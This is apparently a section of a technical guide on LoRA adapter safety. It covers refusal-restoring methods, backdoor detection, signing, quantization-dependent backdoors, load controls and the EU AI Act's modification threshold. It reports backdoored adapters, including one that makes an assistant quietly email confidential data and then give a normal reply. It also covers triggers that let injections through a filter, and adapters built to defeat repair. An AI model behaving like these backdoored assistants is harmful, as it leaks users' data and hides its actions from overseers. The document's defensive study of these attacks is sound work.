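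The researchers trained the gate and a rank-8 adapter together on 261,559 prompts, about half of them harmful. Some of the harmful prompts had a disguised purpose, and some of the harmless ones looked alarming. The adapter learned only from the harmful prompts, paired with refusals or other safe answers, so the method relies on the gate to keep it inactive on harmless ones.

The gate learned partly as an ordinary classifier, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. A second training term compared each harmful prompt $u$ with each harmless prompt $s$ in the same batch:

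$$\max(0,\; m - (g_u - g_s))$$

Here $m$ is the desired gap between the two scores. If $m$ is 0.7 and the prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, the gap is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.2. Training gave most weight to the pairs that the gate separated worst. With a gate trained only as a classifier, the small model Gemma-2-2B had an attack success rate of 3.3% instead of zero and refused 14.4% of harmless prompts instead of 9.6%.

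### What CLEAR gained and lost

The main test compared CLEAR with full fine-tuning and with an ordinary safety adapter that was always on, all trained on the same data. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent:

| Measure | Base model | Full fine-tuning | Adapter always on | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success on HarmBench | 32.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Harmful XSTest prompts refused | 88.5 | 94.0 | 82.5 | 92.5 |
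| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 2.8 | 10.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| School mathematics | 75.1 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 73.5 |
| General knowledge | 66.8 | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.6 |

CLEAR scored up to 7.1 points higher in mathematics than the methods that applied safety training everywhere, but it had no such advantage in general knowledge. On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, wrongful refusals rose from 7 to 12, fewer than with either alternative.

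On Gemma-2-2B, however, CLEAR doubled wrongful refusals from 4.8% to 9.6%, while the always-on adapter's rate was 4.4%. The gate was supposed to prevent such an increase, but an operator can't assume that it will.

The starting figure of 32.3% also looks high. Ding measured 5.6% for the unmodified Llama 3 8B on HarmBench, also with the HarmBench classifier. The gap may come from the choice or formatting of prompts, but it means CLEAR had more to fix in this test than it might have elsewhere. An existing safety-tuned version of the same model, Llama-3-8B-RR, had an attack success rate of 15.5% and showed no drop in mathematics performance.

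The researchers also tried CLEAR on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and attack success fell to 2% or less in all of them. But the gate did not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones well. On average, it scored harmful prompts only 0.24 higher in the largest model, and less than 0.10 higher in the other three. The adapter was therefore acting almost as strongly on harmless prompts as on harmful ones in the three smaller models. These models may have kept their abilities partly because the gate weakened the adapter on all prompts.

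It is unclear whether a safety adapter needs a gate. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA changes a model in directions nearly perpendicular to those its original weights mainly use, and concludes that a plain safety adapter can be a plug-and-play patch that preserves general abilities. In the CLEAR test on Llama, however, the plain adapter lowered the mathematics score by 8.3 points. The two results come from different training data, but the drop in the CLEAR test is a reason not to rely on the geometry alone.

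In the one test under attack, the researchers tampered with Gemma-2-2B's internal vectors at three depths while it processed 100 harmful prompts. The attack success rates were 0.0%, 7.1% and 18.4% with CLEAR, compared with 54.0%, 48.0% and 31.0% with the always-on adapter. CLEAR was combined with an extra defence that pulled the vectors back towards those typical of harmless prompts, so the test doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

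Users of a hosted service cannot alter internal vectors, but they can disguise a request. If the disguised request gets a low score, the base model answers with little or no help from the safety adapter. *CLEAR* acknowledges this risk and notes that it covers only single-turn conversations. Its tests also did not combine the safety adapter with a separate task adapter, which an operator with many variants would have to do.

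### Projecting or pruning the task adapter

Other methods correct the task adapter itself, once, before anyone loads it. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, started from the difference between a chat model's weights and those of the pretrained model it came from:

$$V = W_{aligned} - W_{unaligned}$$

They assumed that $V$ shows the directions in which safety training changed each layer, so they aimed to keep the part of an adapter's update that lies in those directions and discard the rest. For example, if chat training had changed a layer's output only along the first of two axes, an update that shifts the output by $(0.3, 0.4)$ would then shift it by only $(0.3, 0)$.

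An exact projection was slow to compute, so Hsu and colleagues used a faster approximation:

$$\Delta W_{safe} = C\,\Delta W, \qquad C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the overall size of $V$. They replaced the update only in layers where $\Delta W$ and $C\,\Delta W$ pointed in sufficiently different directions, as measured by a similarity threshold.

The approximation rescales the update as well as selecting directions. $C$ multiplies an update by $\lVert V\rVert_F/d$ on average over all $d$ output directions. If $\lVert V\rVert_F$ were 20 and $d$ were 4,096, this factor would be about 0.5%, so an update with no particular relation to $V$ would almost vanish. Safe LoRA may therefore work largely by switching the adapter off in selected layers.

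Safe LoRA worked well in the original tests. After training on the harmless Alpaca instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 86.7%, counting every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. Safe LoRA reduced this to 6.7%, close to the original model's 3.0%. In a second test, the training data mixed dialogue summaries with 100 harmful examples. Safe LoRA changed only about 11% of the adapted layers, which reduced attack success from 45.5% to 8.8% and lowered the summary score by less than a point. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it had to change about 35% of the layers in the same test, and attack success fell only from 20.6% to 10.3%.

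The method needs no training data, but someone has to choose the threshold. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which used Safe LoRA for comparison, tried values from 0.1 to 1.0. $V$ is also only a rough guide to safety, because it contains everything chat training taught the model, including how to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, use the same pair of models but delete suspicious layers of the adapter outright. For layer $i$, they measure the distance between the update and its projection:

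$$d_i = \lVert \Delta W_i - P_i\,\Delta W_i \rVert_F$$

Here $P_i$ is the exact projection for that layer. They then convert the distance to a score:

$$u_i = \frac{s_{max} - s_{min}}{IQR}\,(d_i - \bar{d})$$

Here, $\bar{d}$ is the average distance, $s_{max}$ and $s_{min}$ are the limits of the distances, and $IQR$ is the spread of their middle half. In the main tests, the method removed the ten layers with the highest scores. Only $d_i$ differs between an adapter's layers, so these are the ten with the largest distances. A large update tends to have a large distance, so the method will often remove the layers that training changed most.

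With Llama-2-7B-Chat and harmless Alpaca data, pruning cut the attack success rate from 25.2% to 4.6% and left task performance about the same. Safe LoRA's rate was 7.4%. With Gemma-7B and some harmful training data, pruning cut the rate from 70.5% to 25.6%, still far above the original model's 9.3%.

Pruning more of the adapter's layers did not always make the model safer. In a test on Llama-2, the attack success rate was 6.9% with ten layers removed and 8.6% with twenty, even though removing all of them would have restored the original model's 5.2%.

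### Translating an unsafe adapter into a safe one

Safe LoRA and pruning both assume that one set of safety directions suits every adapter for a given base model. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Snooze, You Lose*. For each of eight subjects, including medicine, law and chemistry, they trained one adapter with safety examples in its data and one without. The difference between the two is the correction that the unsafe adapter needed. The corrections for different subjects had an average cosine similarity of 0.028, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, so the right correction for a medical adapter is a poor guide to the right one for a legal adapter.

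Their alternative, neural weight translation, or NeWTral, trains a network $T$ on many such pairs so that

$$T(W_{unsafe}) \approx W_{safe}$$

where $W$ stands for one of an adapter's small matrices. An operator can then pass a new adapter through the network without having any of its training data.

NeWTral actually contains two translators. The cautious one preserves the adapter's expertise but leaves more harmful behaviour, and the aggressive one does the reverse. A small network blends their outputs:

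$$W_{repaired} = (1-g)\,T_{cautious}(W_{unsafe}) + g\,T_{aggressive}(W_{unsafe})$$

It sets $g$ separately for each matrix, from statistics such as the size and variance of its entries. Unlike CLEAR's gate, which reacts to prompts, this one is applied before any prompt arrives and adds no delay to answers. Repairing one adapter for Qwen2.5-7B took a little over nine minutes.

Arazzi and colleagues tested seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. On average, translation reduced attack success from about 70% to 13%. Accuracy on questions from the adapters' own subjects fell by 3.7 points, compared with 23.0 points for the aggressive translator alone. Two automated attacks that rewrite prompts to get past refusals still succeeded 27.9% and 32.7% of the time, down from 71.8% and 88.9%.

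These results need careful interpretation because all seven base models were pretrained models with no refusal training. The translator added new refusals rather than restoring ones that an adapter had disrupted. An operator whose base model already refuses harmful requests would need a translator trained for that exact model.

The effect was also weaker on adapters from outside the laboratory. On 14 adapters from the Hugging Face Hub, coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve adapters improved, and two got worse by 4 and 6 points. Five of the 14 were intended for a different base model, a chat model, so their results are only a rough guide to how translation would work in normal use.

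Arazzi and colleagues also considered a publisher who has the translator and designs an adapter to defeat it. After translation, one such adapter answered 85.0% of harmful questions, versus 2.5% without the tampering. An operator could use NeWTral to restore safety to adapters from careless publishers, but not to make a hostile publisher's adapter trustworthy.

The older methods did badly in the same study. Safe LoRA removed 25% of its adapters' initial attack success, and Safe Pruning LoRA removed 14%. *CSULoRA* (2026), which shrinks the suspicious parts of an update instead of deleting them, removed 19%. NeWTral removed 85%. In their own Alpaca tests, Safe LoRA and Safe Pruning LoRA had removed 92% and 82%. The new study trained its adapters on specialist subjects for up to 500 passes through the data, compared with five in the earlier tests, which may have made the damage harder to undo.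 The early results don't seem to carry over to every kind of adapter.

### Adding safety examples to the training data

The simplest method in that comparison, mixing safety examples into an adapter's training data from the start, gave the best result. Arazzi and colleagues measured attack success at 2.0% with the safety examples and 71.4% without them.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues had made the case for this early on in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). They trained LoRA adapters for pretrained models on 20,000 general instructions plus up to 2,000 safety examples. Without safety examples, 44 of the 50 answers to malicious instructions that they checked by hand were unsafe. Adding a few hundred, about 3% of the data, made the answers much less harmful and hardly changed the scores on general ability tests. With 2,000, the model wrongly refused or objected to more than half of 50 harmless questions,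 such as how to kill weeds. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also found that too many safety examples made models reject harmless queries.

The quality of the examples matters at least as much as the number. *DataRx* tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and LoRA adapters for seven ordinary tasks, adding one safety example for every hundred task examples. These are the average attack success rates, in per cent, with examples from two public safety datasets:

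| Safety examples added | From BeaverTails | From Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Chosen at random | 59.2 | 7.5 |
| Refusals only, balanced by type of harm | 27.9 | 6.0 |
| Chosen by DataRx | 13.7 | 4.3 |

Random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled the attack success rate, probably because some of the dataset's answers are not safe. Keeping only refusals undid most of this damage. DataRx goes further and prefers prompts that the model currently handles badly. For each example, it calculates

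$$R(\text{dataset's answer}) - R(\text{model's own answer})$$

where $R$ measures how much the model's internal vectors for an answer resemble those for a refusal. It then picks the examples with the largest differences. *GR-SAP* (2026) follows a similar principle with synthetic examples. It makes up 10% of the training data from them and aims for an even split between easy and difficult cases.

General safety examples may not prevent more specific failures. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that learned behaviour appropriate to research and then applied it to privacy-sensitive requests, where it was harmful. Adding general safety data did not reliably help, even with four times as much safety data as task data.

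### What each method requires

Which method an operator can use depends mostly on what the operator has:

| Method | What it needs | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples in the data | The task data, good safety examples and control of the training | During training |
| Safe LoRA and Safe Pruning LoRA | The finished adapter, plus aligned and unaligned versions of the base model | Once, before loading |
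| NeWTral | The finished adapter and a translator for that exact base model | Once, before loading |
| CLEAR | Safety data to train the gate and adapter, and control of the server | On every request |

An operator who trains adapters in-house can start with safety examples, which have the strongest results and add no computation when the model answers. Someone who downloads a finished adapter rarely has its training data, so Safe LoRA and pruning are the easiest methods to try, provided that the base model's developer has released both pretrained and chat versions. NeWTral takes little work for the operator, but whoever builds the translator needs many pairs of safe and unsafe adapters for each base model.

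### A safety adapter can be left out

CLEAR doesn't change the base model's weights, so anyone who runs the model without the safety adapter gets the base model's behaviour, including its 32.3% attack success rate. Any separate safety adapter has this weakness. A customer might request only a task adapter, an engineer might forget the safety adapter during an upgrade, or a feature such as LoRazor's early release might drop it halfway through an answer. The service would keep working in each case, so operators might not notice that the adapter is missing.

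On a hosted service, however, the operator controls whether the safety adapter is used. The serving software can add it to every request and reject any request to turn it off. This takes little extra memory. CLEAR's adapter and gate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct have 5.5 million parameters in total, or about 11 MB at 16 bits per parameter.

The operator could also merge an ordinary safety adapter into the shared base weights so that no request could omit it. The adapter would then always be on, with no gate to turn it off. In the CLEAR test, the model scored almost 7 points lower in mathematics with the adapter always on than with the gated version.

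Even when the safety adapter is loaded by default, a task adapter with a much larger update may outweigh it.

This reply doesn't help once people can download the weights, because they can then choose which adapters to load. They can also remove refusal training from the base model, as Lermen and colleagues showed with Llama 2-Chat 70B, but that takes some fine-tuning and expertise, whereas leaving out an adapter takes neither.

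Methods that change the task adapter itself leave no separate safety part to omit, but someone could still load the original file instead of the repaired one. An operator can check for either mistake after every configuration change by sending a few harmful prompts through the live service and comparing the refusals with those from the last approved test.

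## Checking an adapter before it is loaded

A refusal test can show that an adapter has accidentally weakened the base model's safety behaviour. It is much less likely to reveal a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only on certain inputs, called triggers. Adapters are small files that operators can download from public hubs and load into a running server, so a backdoor in a stranger's adapter can reach users quickly.

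In *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026), Mike Hepburn of Red Hat, which sells software for running AI models, repeated an experiment published by originsec. A 35 MB adapter turned a small Qwen model into an assistant for a drug laboratory. The assistant's email tool was a stand-in that sent no real messages. The assistant answered a public question and emailed a colleague correctly. When a prompt contained confidential drug data, it emailed the data to an outside address and then gave a normal reply that did not mention the email. The base model did none of this. The demonstration used only four prompts, but it shows that a normal-looking answer is weak evidence that an adapter is safe.

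An operator can look for such problems in the adapter's weights, its behaviour or its history.

### Inspecting the weights

Weight inspection needs only the adapter file, so a hub could check every upload without running the model. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tested how much the weights reveal about an adapter's training, looking for safety drift rather than backdoors. Of the 38 rank-8 adapters tested, all for Llama-3.2-3B, ten were healthy, and Paul had altered the other 28 to make the model more harmful, less helpful or more flattering.

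For each adapted matrix, Paul used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that splits the update $\Delta W$ into separate directions and gives each a strength $\sigma_i$. Some of the resulting features describe the update's size. Others describe its shape, such as the stable rank:

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest strength. Strengths of 2, 2 and 2 give a stable rank of 3, because the update is spread evenly over three directions. Strengths of 3, 0.5 and 0.5 give about 1.06, because one direction dominates. A last group of features compares the update's strongest directions with those of an average healthy adapter. These mattered most to the classifier that Paul trained to score the adapters.

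The usual measure for such a classifier is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and Paul's classifier reached 1.00 on 11 test adapters. However, the healthy adapters all came from one training method and the altered ones from others, so the classifier may have detected the method rather than the harm. The AUC was also 1.00 for separating the more harmful adapters from the less helpful ones. This result is more convincing because the two groups shared a training method and all their settings, though the test included only five adapters.

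Paul also gave the models 330 harmful prompts. The average attack success rate was 11.2% with the healthy adapters, 15.3% with the less helpful ones and 26.6% with the more harmful ones. Across these 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and the attack success rate was 0.72. Despite this correlation, the score is a poor measure of how harmful an adapter is, because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1. The less helpful adapters scored near 1 as well, although they were only slightly more harmful than the healthy ones. An operator could use such a score to decide which adapters to test first, but not to decide which are safe.

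The classifier failed on adapters made by a method missing from its training data. It scored every one as healthier than every altered adapter made by the method in its training data, for an AUC of 0.00. These adapters made the model produce repetitive nonsense, so it is unclear whether a working adapter would get past the classifier as easily.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, looked for backdoors specifically. The adapters in this study turn a Qwen2.5 model into a filter for prompt injections, which are instructions that someone inserts into a model's input to hijack it. With a backdoored adapter, the filter lets injections through when the trigger is present. Lelle measured the size of each update and divided it by the square root of the matrix's number of entries, so that large and small matrices were comparable. The spread of these sizes across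 an adapter's 196 matrices gave a single number, which takes less than a second to compute. These are the ranges, in millionths:

| Base model | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 102.4–105.2 | 106.2–111.9 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.8–63.2 | 57.3–64.2 | 0.65 |

The number separated the two groups perfectly on the smaller model but hardly at all on the larger one, where changing the random seed for training affected it more than adding a backdoor did. Lelle tried 19 such statistics, and the best of them on the larger model caught 9 of 19 backdoored adapters without flagging a clean one. On a small Llama model, a different statistic worked best. The threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. The threshold for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32. An adapter's configuration file normally states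 its rank, so an operator can adjust the threshold, but this requires clean adapters of the same rank and base model for comparison.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports better results on a larger collection of 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Its method was 97% accurate, compared with 80% for calling every adapter clean, and raised false alarms on fewer than 2% of the clean ones. The method looks for updates concentrated in a few directions. On Lelle's adapters, measures of concentration did little better than chance, so this sign of a backdoor may depend on how the adapter was made.

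Even a 2% false-alarm rate is a problem for a large hub. Suppose 10 of its 10,000 adapters have backdoors, and a detector catches all 10 but also flags 2% of the rest. It flags about 210 adapters, and fewer than one in twenty of those has a backdoor. At the same rate, an operator with 20 adapters would get less than one false alarm on average, which a person can easily investigate.

For complete models, Microsoft researchers recommend a different weight check, which compares each model with its declared base before deployment and after every update, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while the tampering they studied makes large changes to a few weight vectors. The comparison is simpler for an unmerged adapter, because its file already contains the difference from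 the base model. But Lelle's backdoors involved small changes spread over many matrices, which a search for a few large changes would probably miss.

Microsoft also suggests having AI agents audit the weights. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objected that the proposal included no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos concedes that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

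### Testing for hidden behaviour

A behavioural test runs the adapted model and looks for inputs that change its answers in ways they shouldn't. Lelle's test takes injections that the filter ought to catch and puts each of 21 short openings in front of them. For each opening $p$, it measures the share $r_p$ of injections that the filter now lets through. It then computes the average share $\bar{r}$ and the gap between the worst opening and the average:

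$$\text{gap} = \max_p r_p - \bar{r}$$

With one clean adapter, the worst opening let 2% of injections through and the average across openings was close to zero, a gap of about 2 percentage points. With one strongly backdoored adapter, the worst opening let all of them through and the average was 30%, a gap of 70 points. A large gap suggests that a backdoor responds to something specific, and a high average suggests that it responds to many openings.

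Lelle tried the test on 30 backdoored and 4 clean adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. An operator doesn't normally know the trigger, so Lelle also removed it from the openings, and then removed everything that resembled it:

| Openings in the test | Caught by the gap | Caught by the average | Clean adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including the trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4 |
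| Similar wording, but not the trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4 |
| Nothing similar to the trigger | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 0 of 4 |

The test therefore worked without the exact trigger as long as one of the openings was close to it. The adapters it missed all had backdoors that worked only some of the time.

The zeros in the table don't establish a low false-alarm rate, because Lelle set each threshold just high enough to flag none of the four clean adapters. Even in an independent test, zero false alarms on four clean adapters would not rule out a true rate of 50%.

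Lelle made three more adapters with a second trigger, and they exposed a more serious weakness. Their backdoors worked between 67% and 90% of the time. When the test had no openings similar to the new trigger, their gaps were 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while a clean adapter's was 0.029, so the gap was useless for finding them. Two of the three could be detected from the average, and the other was right at the threshold. Someone who knows which openings a standard test uses can choose a trigger unlike any of them.

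The behavioural test transferred to other base models better than the weight statistic did. With the threshold from the smaller Qwen model, it flagged all six backdoored adapters tested on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and passed the only clean adapter. It also worked on the small Llama model.

Lelle's adapters all do a task with only two possible answers, so wrong answers are easy to count. Testing a general assistant is harder. In Hepburn's demonstration, the trigger was a topic rather than a phrase, so no list of suspicious openings would cover it. Hepburn suggests testing with confidential-looking material, prompts that should not lead to any tool use, and marked decoy data that should never leave the system. The test also has to record every action the model takes, because someone who read only the replies in that demonstration would have seen nothing wrong.

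Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that does not require users to guess the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise some of the examples that created the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, searches that text for fragments that change the model's internal behaviour in characteristic ways, and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), the scanner needs the model's files and works best when a trigger always produces the same output. It may therefore work poorly on a backdoor like Hepburn's, which responds to a topic and copies different data each time.

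Security companies are also starting to offer checks for adapters. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. CrowdStrike sells security products, so a buyer should ask for results on adapters that the company did not use to develop the detector. Lelle's results suggest also asking how many clean adapters the test included, whether the detector was developed using similar triggers, and which base models and ranks the test covered.

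### Signing and provenance

Provenance checks concern where an adapter came from and whether anyone has changed it since. The simplest uses a digest, a number computed from a file's contents. With SHA-256, the common standard, changing a single weight gives a completely different digest. An operator who approves an adapter can record its digest and have the server reject any file that doesn't match. Hepburn recommends this over relying on a name such as "latest", because the publisher can later put a different file under the same name.

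A signature adds the signer's identity. The signer signs the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the file and that it hasn't changed. Hepburn advises recording who trained the adapter, on which base model and with what data, and signing the result. Tools such as Sigstore and Cosign already do this for ordinary software. In SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown*, the software-security organisation OWASP warns that most models come without signatures and with little information about their origins.

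Hepburn also recommends keeping approved adapters in a private registry rather than fetching them from a public hub each time a server starts. This prevents a change on the hub from reaching users untested. An operator using NVIDIA's adapter store could similarly restrict who may write to the directory and check the digest of every file in it.

However, signing can't show that an adapter is safe, because a publisher who adds a backdoor can still give the file a valid signature. In Lelle's scenario the publisher is the attacker, so provenance checks would help only if the operator already had a reason to distrust that publisher. They are more useful against someone who replaces a good file with a bad one, and they help investigators trace a bad adapter afterwards.

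The approved file also has to be the one that runs. Merging an adapter, compressing it with others or repairing its safety behaviour creates a new file with a new digest, which needs its own test and signature.

### Testing the version that will run

An adapter can behave differently when the base model is quantized, or compressed to fewer bits per weight, as Apple's on-device model is. Testing at full precision checks $W + \Delta W$, but users get $Q(W) + \Delta W$, where $Q(W)$ is the quantized $W$. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* that a backdoor can depend on this difference. Their adapters behaved normally at full precision but made wrong decisions once the base model was quantized.

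One of their tests used a content-moderation adapter for Llama-3.1-8B. These are the percentages of requests about a restricted category that the adapted model wrongly labelled safe:

| Base model | Ordinary adapter | Backdoored adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 8-bit weights | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| 4-bit weights, five methods | 6.7–10.0 | 47.7–94.0 |

A behavioural test at full precision could not have distinguished the two adapters. Simple weight statistics would not have helped either, because the overall size of the update was 14.82 for the ordinary adapter and 14.85 for the backdoored one. Averaged over the five methods, the error rate was 75.3% when the researchers kept the adapter separate and 53.8% when they merged it before quantizing.

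Quantization can also make a benign adapter less accurate. The accuracy score of an ordinary Mistral-7B adapter for classifying financial news fell from 95.6 to about 79 under two of the five quantization methods and by less than 2 points under the others. An operator therefore has a reason to test an adapter at the deployed precision even when its publisher is trustworthy.

Li and colleagues propose a paired audit that runs the same prompts at both precisions. The operator first sorts prompts with known correct answers into groups, such as safe and unsafe requests. For each group $c$, the audit computes

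$$H_c = \frac{\text{prompts answered correctly before quantization and wrongly after}}{\text{all prompts in the group}}$$

and rejects the adapter if $H_c$ exceeds a limit for any group. Suppose a group has 60 unsafe requests, and quantization turns 30 correct answers into wrong ones. $H_c$ is then 50%, far above the 12.5% limit that the researchers used for moderation. Corrections elsewhere can't hide these errors, because the audit doesn't subtract them.

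The audit detected the backdoored adapters 99% to 100% of the time, across three tasks and five quantization methods. It wrongly rejected ordinary adapters 4% of the time in one combination of task and method, 1% in another and never in the rest. These percentages come from repeating the audit with 100 sets of prompts on the same few adapters. They show that the result doesn't depend much on the choice of prompts, but are weaker evidence of how the audit would do on a hundred different adapters. The limits for two of the three tasks were loose, at 50%, so a weaker backdoor could have passed.

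The audit counts only new errors, so it misses a backdoor that works at both precisions. An operator still needs to run an ordinary test of the deployed version, and the comparison can then help show whether quantization caused a failure. Li and colleagues also repaired the backdoored adapters by training them further on the quantized model with up to 256 trusted examples, which lowered the average error rate in the moderation test from 75.3% to 5.9%. An operator with no such examples would do better to discard the adapter.

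The base model's version has to match as well. A mismatch won't show in the adapter's digest, which stays the same when the base model changes. The test server should also use the production system prompt, adapter strength and tools. If the service applies several adapters at once, the operator has to test those combinations.

Operators should test an adapter both with the guardrails off, to see what the adapter itself does, and with them on, to see what users will receive. If an adapter passes only with the guardrails on, its safety depends on a separate component that somebody may later change or switch off. An operator might still accept that for some tasks, but should know about the dependence.

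### Who may load an adapter

Testing adapters is of little use if someone can load an untested one afterwards. vLLM can load and unload adapters while the server is running, but only if an operator enables a setting that is off by default. Hepburn quotes a warning from vLLM's source code that the setting "should ONLY be used for local development!" Operators sometimes copy it into production anyway, along with the rest of a test configuration.

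When the setting is on, anyone who can reach the server's control interface can load an adapter, use it and unload it. This may leave no trace beyond ordinary records of successful requests. Hepburn therefore recommends leaving the setting off and giving the server a fixed list of approved adapters at startup. Apple's entitlement for app developers served a similar purpose.

A fixed list suits a service with a few dozen adapters. It is less practical for a service whose customers upload new ones every day, because the operator would have to keep restarting the servers. Such a service could let only one internal program load adapters, have that program accept only approved digests, and let customers request adapters by name. As Hepburn also recommends, the server should require authentication and accept connections only from the service's own gateway, and automatic checks should block any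 deployment with the unsafe setting. Red Hat sells products that enforce these rules, but the rules don't depend on its products.

The operator should record which adapter handled each request. The record should include the adapter's digest, since the file behind a name can change, as well as the base model's version and precision. A SHA-256 digest takes 32 bytes, or 32 MB for a million requests. If someone later finds a backdoor, the operator can work out which answers it may have affected and which customers to tell. A service that combines adapters or drops one partway through an answer has to record that too.

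Any change to the base model, the quantization or the serving software is a reason to repeat the tests. At the earlier estimate of 80 seconds per 400-prompt test, testing 100 adapters would take a little over two hours on one GPU, plus the time for judging. Most operators could do that after every update. Tests for particular triggers or tools would take longer, especially if people have to review the results.

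Since some backdoors will pass every test, the operator should also limit the damage they can do. A separate guardrail model may catch a harmful answer, but it would not have stopped the email in Hepburn's demonstration unless it also checked the model's use of tools. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft advises giving AI agents only the permissions they need, running agent-written code in isolation, restricting agents' outgoing network traffic and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. A rule allowing the assistant to email only colleagues would have blocked the transfer of the drug data, whatever triggered it.

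*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* compared defences that act before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that those built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. This is a further reason to use several kinds of protection.

Guardrail adapters from a public hub need the same checks. Lelle's backdoored adapters were prompt-injection filters, and one of Li and colleagues' was a content moderator. An operator who downloaded either for extra safety would have installed a backdoor in the guardrail itself.

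## The European Union's rule on who answers for a modified model

If an adapter weakens a model's refusals and someone is harmed, responsibility could fall on the company that trained the base model, the person who trained the adapter, or the operator that served the two together. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, partly settles this by putting most duties on the provider, defined as whoever develops a model or system and places it on the EU market under their own name. A deployer, who uses an AI system professionally, has fewer duties.

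Under the Act, a fine-tuned model can count as a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when the person who fine-tuned it becomes its provider. The European Commission proposed a test in July 2025. Under the test's main criterion, someone who trains an ordinary LoRA adapter is far from qualifying as a provider, regardless of how the adapter changes the model's refusals.

### The one-third test

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the test. As a rough guide, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. The most advanced of these are models "with systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model is one of them if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

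Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result only if there is a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The indicative criterion for such a change is

$$C_{mod} > \frac{1}{3}\,C_{orig}$$

where $C_{mod}$ is the number of operations used to train the modification and $C_{orig}$ the number used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot be expected to know $C_{orig}$ and cannot estimate it, a fixed number replaces the right-hand side. This is a third of $10^{25}$ if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ if it does not.

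It isn't always clear who modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through its maker's online service, the maker usually keeps control of the weights, and the Commission says this control may be an important factor in deciding who the modifier is. If the maker counts as the modifier, the fine-tuned model is a later stage of the maker's own model. The adapter author's position therefore matters most with open-weight models, which anyone can download and train.

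A modifier who exceeds the threshold takes on duties only for the modification. They must document the change, have a copyright policy for the new training data, publish a summary of that data and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Some open-source releases are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements. The duty to assess and reduce risks applies only to models with systemic risk.

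An 8-billion-parameter model is normally well below the systemic-risk threshold. Someone who modified one heavily enough to become its provider might have to report test results, but these rules would not require that person or the original maker to make the model refuse anything.

### Where an adapter falls

For large language models that use all their parameters for every token, the Commission accepts a common estimate of training compute:

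$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the figures for Llama 3 8B:

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

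The one-third line is therefore at $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations. An adapter trained on 10 million tokens takes about

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 10^7 = 4.8 \times 10^{17}$$

which falls short of the line by a factor of 500,000. The number of parameters cancels out of this comparison, so the author would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, a third of what the original model saw. The estimate even overstates the adapter's compute, because LoRA skips most of the work of calculating updates for the frozen weights.

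Even 500 passes through these 10 million tokens, the most that Arazzi and colleagues used, would fall short of the threshold by a factor of 1,000. The combined compute of 20 adapters, each trained for one pass, would fall short by a factor of 25,000. The fallback threshold is lower, at $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, but a single such adapter would still miss it by a factor of about 70,000.

### Who is responsible below the line

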